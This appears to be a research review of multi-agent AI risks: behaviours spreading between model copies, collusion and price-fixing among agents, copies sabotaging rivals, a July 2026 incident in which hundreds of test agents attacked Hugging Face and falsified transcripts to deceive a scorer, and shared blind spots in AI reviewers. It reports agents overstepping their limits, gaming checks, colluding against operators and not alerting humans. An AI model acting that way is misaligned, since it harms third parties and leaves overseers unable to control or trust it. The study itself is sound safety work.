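Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a version that works without training. They first found three-digit numbers that happened to shift a model's preferences. For instance, telling a Qwen2.5-7B agent to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then put six copies in a chain, gave the first copy one of these numbers and told it to spread its love of that number. No message in the conversations they kept named the animal.

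The bias persisted through the whole chain but weakened. With the strongest number for the lion, the first agent named the animal 66 times as often as with random numbers, and the sixth agent 6 times as often. For the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only 3 of 10 animals. The effect on honesty was small. In chains of three, numbers chosen to make agents less truthful lowered their accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by 0.4 to 1 percentage point on average, compared with numbers chosen to make them more truthful.

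Weckbecker and colleagues note that the link between a number and an animal is specific to a model, though they did not test a chain of agents running on different models. An agent on another model would probably not start to favour lions, but it could still express enthusiasm for 613 to the next agent. If that agent ran on the first model, the preference for lions might reappear. In that case, mixing models would protect some agents without stopping the preference from spreading to others.

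### Ideas that ask to be passed on

An agent can also try, more openly, to persuade others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that urge an agent to adopt a goal and pass it on. They had a language model rewrite such messages over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project. In another, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files, so an idea could reach the next agent only if it was saved in a file.

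Some messages spread through many such meetings, including one that got agents to delete a user's files. An agent that had copied the message into the file loaded with its standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. When the message was in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent forgot to mention it. If a carrier has a chance *p* of infecting each agent it meets, the number of carriers grows when each one meets more than 1/*p* others. At these rates, two meetings per carrier would be enough for a message stored with the standing instructions, and six for one in an ordinary file.

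Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless judge the present threat to be limited. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the harmful ones even when they were in its instructions, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. A short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas protected them almost completely. The researchers tried more than 150 messages designed to overcome this warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to clean up its files. In posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, the researchers found many attempts to spread ideas but no clear case of an idea passing from one agent to a second and then to a third.

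They expect ideas to survive less well in a more varied population, but they don't report testing this. If half of an infected agent's contacts ran on an immune model, a *p* of 55% would fall to about 28%, and each infected agent would need four meetings instead of two for the idea to keep spreading.

The warning worked far better here than in Vaid's teams after an acceptance, probably because the message spreads differently from the cheats in those teams. A message that has to include a request to pass it on is easy to recognise, and the warning described exactly what to look for. Agents copy a cheat from a shared record without being asked, because it solves their problem, even though their instructions already forbid it. The next agent to read their submissions then sees the cheat too.

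## Collusion and conflict between copies

Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests or instructions of the people they serve. It differs from ordinary teamwork in who gets hurt. Two agents that agree to approve each other's work without checking it cooperate as smoothly as two that agree on a file name, but their operator ends up with unchecked work. Agents that copy a cheat from one another are not necessarily colluding, because they may not be cooperating. Price-fixing fits the definition less neatly, because the sellers that the agents work for gain and the customers lose, but economists still count it as collusion.

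Collusion is explicit when agents put an agreement into words, and tacit when each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, without anyone proposing it. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it may not cover tacit collusion between agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that the harm to customers comes from high prices, whatever reasoning produced them.

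### The argument from likeness

Cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma because neither player can rely on the other. Copies may be better able to cooperate because they run on the same weights and so probably reason alike. An agent can then predict its copy's choice by working out what it would do itself, and if it decides to cooperate, it can expect the copy to cooperate too. If this is right, copies could collude without communicating, and an overseer who read all their messages would find no evidence of it.

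Suppose that copies A and B play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that B does whatever A does. A then expects 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p* points from cooperating and 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At *p* = 0.9, A expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

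How often two copies act alike is a poor guide to *p*, though. If a model cooperates at random 90% of the time, two copies will make the same choice 82% of the time, well above 5/7 (about 71%). But each copy chooses independently, so B has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever A does. A therefore expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. A's choice is evidence about B's only if it comes from reasoning that B is likely to repeat, and B is less likely to repeat it if the two copies have different instructions or histories.

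The payoffs come from a 1983 essay about people, reprinted in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. *Scientific American* provided the money. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter reasoned that a valid argument must convince every rational person, just as children in different counties all get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. He concluded that rational players in the same position will all choose the same letter, and that they all do better if it is C. He called players who see this "superrational".

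Most of the friends were not persuaded. Of the first seven whose replies appear in the essay, five defected, including Axelrod, who devised the norms game. One of the two who cooperated decided by flipping a coin.

### The causal objection

The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the letter but also defected, because one player's choice has no effect on anyone else's. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, made the same objection in general form. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and gets a million if a predictor foresaw that the player would leave it. Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and gets a million only if the other prisoner leaves theirs.

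With these sums, a prisoner who treats their own choice as evidence should decline the thousand if their partner's average reliability as a predictor is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. Lewis averaged the probability that the two choices match if the prisoner takes the money and the probability that they match if the prisoner declines it. For the copies that cooperate at random, these probabilities are 90% and 10%. Their average is 50%, no better than chance, so the copies' 82% agreement gives them no reason to cooperate.

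Lewis accepts that those who decline the thousand will probably get their million. He would take the thousand anyway, however alike the partners are, because his choice doesn't affect whether the million arrives, and taking the thousand makes him a thousand dollars richer. The same is true for copies, since A's decision doesn't change what happens in B's run, and A does better by defecting whatever B does.

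Philosophers call these positions evidential and causal decision theory, and they have not settled which is right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) supports the evidential view for AI agents. It describes agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about others that deliberate similarly, and shows that this lets them cooperate in ways that classical game theory rules out.

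The objection has less force if the players can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Someone who expects to face CliqueBot has an ordinary causal reason to submit CliqueBot too, since the opponent will defect against any other program. Programs that aren't copies can also cooperate safely if each can prove enough about what the other will do. But language-model agents usually can't inspect one another's weights, and even two agents with identical weights may have different instructions.

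### Alike and uncooperative

Both sides of the philosophical dispute assume that copies will choose alike, but copies that choose alike could all cooperate or all defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, against one another and against fixed strategies. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano would be extremely alike, and both would almost always defect.

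Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Two copies that both play this way will stop cooperating in the same round. Anthropic saw something similar among copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly reduced their scores. One possible cause is that the last round was approaching. Anthropic ran no mixed groups for comparison, but the result fits the half of the argument from likeness that says copies reason alike, although here their reasoning led them to defect.

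### Telling a model that its partner is similar

An agent can act on the argument only if it believes that it is facing something like itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and then had each model play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

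| Model | Response as stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell back to never |
| GPT-4o | Chose partly at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

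The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at similarities between 60% and 80%. The similarity above which a model should cooperate depends on what its partner does when it doesn't make the same choice. If the partner does the opposite, the earlier calculation gives a threshold of 75% with these payoffs. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. The models' written reasoning usually assumed that the partner would defect. When Kundu and colleagues made each player's cooperation worth 3 more points to the other, this second threshold fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost always at similarities of 10% to 30%.

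The models' reasoning also split along the lines of the philosophical dispute. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker beyond its control, as Lewis would, and defected even at 100% similarity. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the models' reasoning. Concern for the players' joint welfare was rare, and the models that cooperated did so mostly to maximise their own scores.

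A model that cooperates when told its partner is 90% similar will also cooperate with a different developer's model if told the same about it, so none of this requires the partner to be a copy. Kundu and colleagues cite a related experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two were the same model.

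Some models also cooperated without any useful information about similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. So an agent could get some others to cooperate by falsely claiming to be similar to them.

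The experiment is only indirect evidence about collusion, because nobody outside the game lost anything when the players cooperated. Kundu and colleagues do warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. The effect was also much weaker in a game with more than two players, and real price-fixing often involves more than two.

### Price-fixing among copies

Anthropic tested larger groups in a pricing game, in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same goods, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a game can win customers by undercutting each other, so prices should fall towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

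When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic regards this as collusion too. However, matching prices prove collusion only if they are higher than competition would allow, since sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market. Because all the agents were copies, the game can't show whether different models would have colluded less.

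### Pricing by copies and by different models

Lee made that comparison in markets of four firms that could not communicate. A cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek set each firm's prices for 200 rounds. Lee ran 20 markets for each of eleven combinations of models. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05. Lee scored each market's profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly).

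Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79% on average, copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, copies of DeepSeek 24% and copies of GPT-5 nano −15%. The table compares the mixed markets with the average for the same models among their own copies.

| Models in the market | Mixed market | Average of the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
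| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixed markets scored 31% overall and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models scored clearly lower than its single-model counterparts, and that result passed just one of two tests that corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT may account for much of the remaining difference. Without the markets containing GPT, pairs of different models averaged 66% and single-model markets 58%, so mixing did not weaken collusion among the other three models.

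A low score doesn't always mean that customers did well. GPT's copies never settled on a price, and in 14 of 20 markets their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. The average of 2.62 was bad for both the firms and their customers. In the four-model market, by contrast, customers did nearly as well as they would have under competition.

Lee attributes the mixed results to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing that price. All 220 Gemini firms opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude firms at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so a market with a Gemini firm in it started higher and usually settled higher. Shared biases like this also shape conventions, and they can hurt the sellers too. In four of Gemini's 20 single-model markets, all four firms stayed at 3.00, where they earned less than half of what they would have earned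 by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Collusion also has a standard explanation that doesn't depend on likeness at all. Suppose a seller values each round's profit at a fraction *δ* of the previous round's. It can keep to a high price and earn π*c* every round, or undercut once, earn π*d*, and then earn only the competitive profit π*n* because the others retaliate forever. Keeping the high price pays if π*c*/(1 − *δ*) is at least π*d* + *δ*π*n*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to

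*δ* ≥ (π*d* − π*c*)/(π*d* − π*n*)

In Lee's market, a firm earns 0.20 at the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone cuts its price to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. The right-hand side is then 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54, so a reasonably patient seller gains by colluding, whatever model its rivals run on. But after round 30, Claude and Gemini firms answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five, much less often than this theory assumes. Their prices seem to have stayed high mostly because the firms had stopped adjusting them.

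Keppo and colleagues varied patience and other differences between sellers one at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |

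Differences in the agents' instructions (patient or short-sighted) and in the data they could see weakened collusion by more than half. A difference in model size hardly mattered, as the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed it. Two firms that use the same model with different goals or data may therefore find it harder to collude than two firms that use different models with the same goals and data.

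The number of sellers also mattered. Groups of three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive level, groups of four charged 11% and groups of five charged 3%. If similarity were enough to sustain collusion, adding copies should have made little difference, because five copies are as alike as two. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, but in a different market and with different models.

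Evidence from other comparisons is mixed. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as same-model pairs. Assad and colleagues found that in German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may need similar sellers. It is weak evidence about copies, since the two stations may have used different software.

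### Collusion that outlives its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested several ways an operator might end collusion between pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, but the log was always too large for the channel between them. The agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything, while a reward for correct verdicts usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents broke the rule and accepted.

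Cahyono saved 45 histories in which copies of one model had begun to collude, 15 for each of three models, and restarted them under different conditions. Agents that had never received the reward never colluded. But the pairs that had begun to collude mostly carried on after a notice told them that the reward had ended:

| Model | Reward continued | Reward ended, agents told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 56% |
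| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 97% |

Only nine of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. In the others, agents started to accept without discussing it, so an overseer searching their messages for a deal would have missed four in five cases. Collusion that began tacitly lasted almost as well as collusion that began with an agreement.

Replacing one of the two agents ended the collusion only when no reward was offered. It ended because the new agent always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion usually formed again within five episodes, even if the new agent ran on a different model.

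| Remaining agent | Newcomer on the same model | Newcomer on another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 18 of 30 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 22 of 30 |

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer ran on a different model and in 43 of 60 when it ran on the same one. Cahyono also ran pairs in which both agents started afresh with the reward on. Copies began to collude within five episodes in 21 of 45 runs, and pairs of different models did so at nearly the same rate, in 38 of 90. Which models were used mattered much more than whether the two agents shared one. Fresh pairs of DeepSeek copies always colluded, while GPT-6-Luna copies did so in 2 of 15 runs.

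The habit was stored in the agents' memory. Wiping both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended the collusion in every case, but it usually continued when only the past chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts were removed. Penalties were unreliable. A message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate to 19% but left the other two models above 80%.

The most reliable remedy was to fix the cause of the collusion. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and planted faulty work for them to judge. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none of 135 for agents with wiped memories.

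This is a mild form of collusion. Agents could not usefully follow the rule, and Cahyono accepts that relying on a summary was a reasonable way to adapt, but is worried because they kept doing it when they no longer had a reason to. When agents collude for profit, as sellers do, the problem cannot be fixed as easily because the profit itself is the cause.

### Copies with conflicting tasks

The argument from likeness assumes that both agents want the same kind of outcome. Copies often won't, because an agent's goals come largely from its instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Only one version could end up in use. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

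With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised hostile code as another agent's. Shared weights may even have made the fights worse, since agents that respond to an attack in the same way will all escalate. This is only a guess, because there was no mixed group for comparison.

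The fights ended differently depending on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. A truce often began when the agents realised that they had conflicting orders and that none of them was being malicious. They apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. But even Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so greater skill also made them quicker to use force.

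In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled their conflict without waiting for a human. They agreed to test which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had given them. The agent working in Rust had privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. As in collusion, the agents agreed among themselves to drop two users' instructions, and those users had no say in the terms, though three users with conflicting orders might welcome such a contest as a sensible compromise.

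## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put agents in contact on purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to test separately found one another, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

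### How the attack began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into one program through one named weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, and OpenAI's set-up was supposed to keep agents off the internet and away from one another. The rule that each agent works alone and within its test was therefore enforced partly by instructions and partly by a barrier. Once agents got past the barrier, whether they followed the rule was up to them.

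Many tasks had no solution, because agents could not get the flag through the named weakness. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help in a shared internal service where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger work budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out assignments. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent.

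The agents soon learned how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Over a thousand agents pooled their findings without correcting this mistake, probably because they relied on the same published description.

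On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Among 533 agents already on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20.

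### Almost one model

About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the attack mainly to the internal model. According to OpenAI's technical report, a third model took part only in separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

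The attackers were therefore close to a single-model population, and their tasks were also similar. Their messages were often too terse for an outsider to follow, yet other agents seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had some of the missing context because they ran on the same or similar models.

Investigators searched for agents that had used the board and found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents (29%) joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the internal model's agents. These percentages are approximate, and the Sol agents may have had less time or smaller budgets, so the gap may not reflect a difference in willingness. Both models also used the same board, so the comparison doesn't show whether a population of identical copies behaves differently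 from a mixed one.

### "Peers doing it"

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." For this agent, OpenAI's rule worked as a norm in Bicchieri's sense, and the agent stopped following it once others were breaking it.

It is unclear how many agents reasoned this way. An AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

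| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail. The list also has no category for treating others' participation as permission, so it can't show how common that was.

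### Rules of their own

While breaking OpenAI's rule, the agents developed rules for dealing with one another. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and used VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was in charge of a shared file or project. In one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a certain file. When the file vanished and the owner did not answer, another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and waited for any veto. It then restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

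The agents did not always follow the group's own rules. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained on the board that a peer had ignored requests to pause. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold but decided to respect it anyway. Few of the attackers kept to OpenAI's rules when they saw others breaking them.

One convention that spread among the agents was the personal mailbox. An agent created one on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers where to leave replies. Others eventually adopted the practice. Two copies could thus invent the same practice, but it spread only when others responded. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that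 day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

### Giving up a run for the group

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. One agent volunteered for such a test, and its transcript ended just afterwards. Its peers warned everyone not to repeat the test. Long-running agents looked for volunteers that had little budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

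One recruit promised to take part but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the recruit mentioned fairness, its poor chance of passing and a duty to "obey collective", and it appears to have gone ahead. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational.

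An agent in this position has reason to volunteer even if it cares only a little about others. Suppose it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 1% chance of finding a trick that lets 300 others pass. Volunteering gives up 0.02 expected passes and creates 3 expected passes for others, so it is worthwhile if the agent values a peer's pass at more than 0.7% of its own. Agents with more to lose were more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have spoiled its score.

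Wijk and colleagues saw no attempts to free-ride and few explicit trades. Agents usually posted their findings even when these didn't help with their own task. This contrasts with the public goods experiments in which reasoning models argued for free-riding, perhaps because posting a discovery did little to reduce an agent's own chances of success.

### Who objected

A few agents objected. One decided that another's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could use a hijacked account to email the owner of a private dataset. A peer vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. The peer's name matches the name of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so an agent could help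 lead the attack and still refuse one part of it.

None of these agents tried to stop the attack as a whole. Out of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none of those agents did. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead. One agent that saw an exposed private key called on its peers to contain the problem urgently, treating the group that had caused it as the authority responsible for fixing it.

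### Why the rule failed

The 90% participation rate overstates how readily an ordinary agent would have joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. If it had launched 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of the total. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. This selection would also help explain why so few agents on the board objected.

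The agents also had a common incentive. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. A general way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so they had reason to cooperate even if they had nothing else in common. But the incentive doesn't explain why they broke into another company's systems instead of giving up.

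The sudden rise in participation suggests that behaviour spread between agents. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects after one discovered the method of attack and another posted a working copy. As in Vaid's experiments on copied cheats, the agents received both a method and some sign from their peers' conduct that using it was acceptable. Because both arrived within the same few hours, it is impossible to tell from this incident which mattered more.

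Shared dispositions probably made the agents more willing to cooperate and slower to stop. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had sometimes mistakenly rewarded it for getting around restrictions. Agents had been improvising message boards during training since May. In July, they set up two boards within about five hours of each other. The agent that started the second did not know about the first, so this looks more like a shared habit than imitation.

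The weights were only part of the cause. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product.

OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of contacting one another came from training in which agents delegate work to each other. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over time. Training to delegate may also have taught agents to defer. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. But only a quarter of the agents in the sample of 100 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and agents sometimes ignored one another's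 requests. Deference probably explains more about how the agents worked together than about why they joined.

A population of several models would have changed some of these causes more than others:

| Cause | Likely effect of mixing models |
|---|---|
| Selection | Small, since the board would still attract agents looking for a way to cheat |
| Common incentive | None, if the tasks were impossible for every model |
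| Spread between agents | Slower if some models refused to join, but the method would still work for the rest |
| Shared dispositions | Weaker if the other models gave up sooner or were readier to alert a human |
| Training to defer | Weaker if the other models had not had similar training |

These are predictions, because no comparison with a mixed population exists. Sol's presence hardly provides one, because Sol comes from the same developer and accounted for only one in twenty attackers.

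### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company agreed with them on seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not test the training-based explanations, which rest on OpenAI's own account. They also could not rerun an agent without the board or with different peers, because they had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

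The investigators' records improved over three visits. The first 285 or so transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity, but the final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the main board. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

There was so much text that they also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The count of three to six agents that considered alerting a human also comes from Sol's searches, so it is less certain than a count by human readers would be.

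### Coordination between copies of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a smaller case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

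One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol may partly reflect one agent's influence on later ones.

As at OpenAI, the task was hard, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe that it had no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people.

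The case shows that unauthorised coordination can occur in models other than OpenAI's internal one. It is weaker evidence that copies coordinate without being trained to, because, according to Anderson, Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in a similar way.

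## Oversight of agents that share a model

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on one of the attacking models to read the transcripts, and operators do something similar whenever they have one copy of a model check another's work. Hardly anyone has tested this arrangement in a working population of agents. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models grade single answers, and these compare how judges treat models that resemble them to different degrees.

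### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose five AI reviewers check everything an agent does, any one of them can flag a violation, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given violation with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the five reviewers are copies of one model. Each misses 10% of violations, and 6 of those 10 percentage points come from a kind of violation that the model never recognises. All five miss that 6%. Each reviewer also misses 4 in 94 of the remaining violations, but all five miss the same one so rarely that the share missed by the whole group stays close to 6%.

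| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6.00% |

The second copy provides nearly all the benefit of adding copies. An operator who tested each reviewer separately would find the same 10% miss rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the operator would have to plant violations and count how often the reviewers miss the same ones.

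Even 6% may be too low if the agents under review are also copies. A tester chooses which violations to plant, but copies may mostly break rules in cases where, as reviewers, they would excuse the breach, as in the earlier example of the skipped tests. If half of the agents' real violations fall in the blind spot, at least half will go undetected, no matter how many copies review them.

Shared blind spots also make unanimity much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still a good sign, because when the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI monocultures, suggests treating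 unanimous agreement as a possible red flag, especially in ambiguous or novel situations, but this would go too far as a general rule.

### Judges and the models they resemble

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

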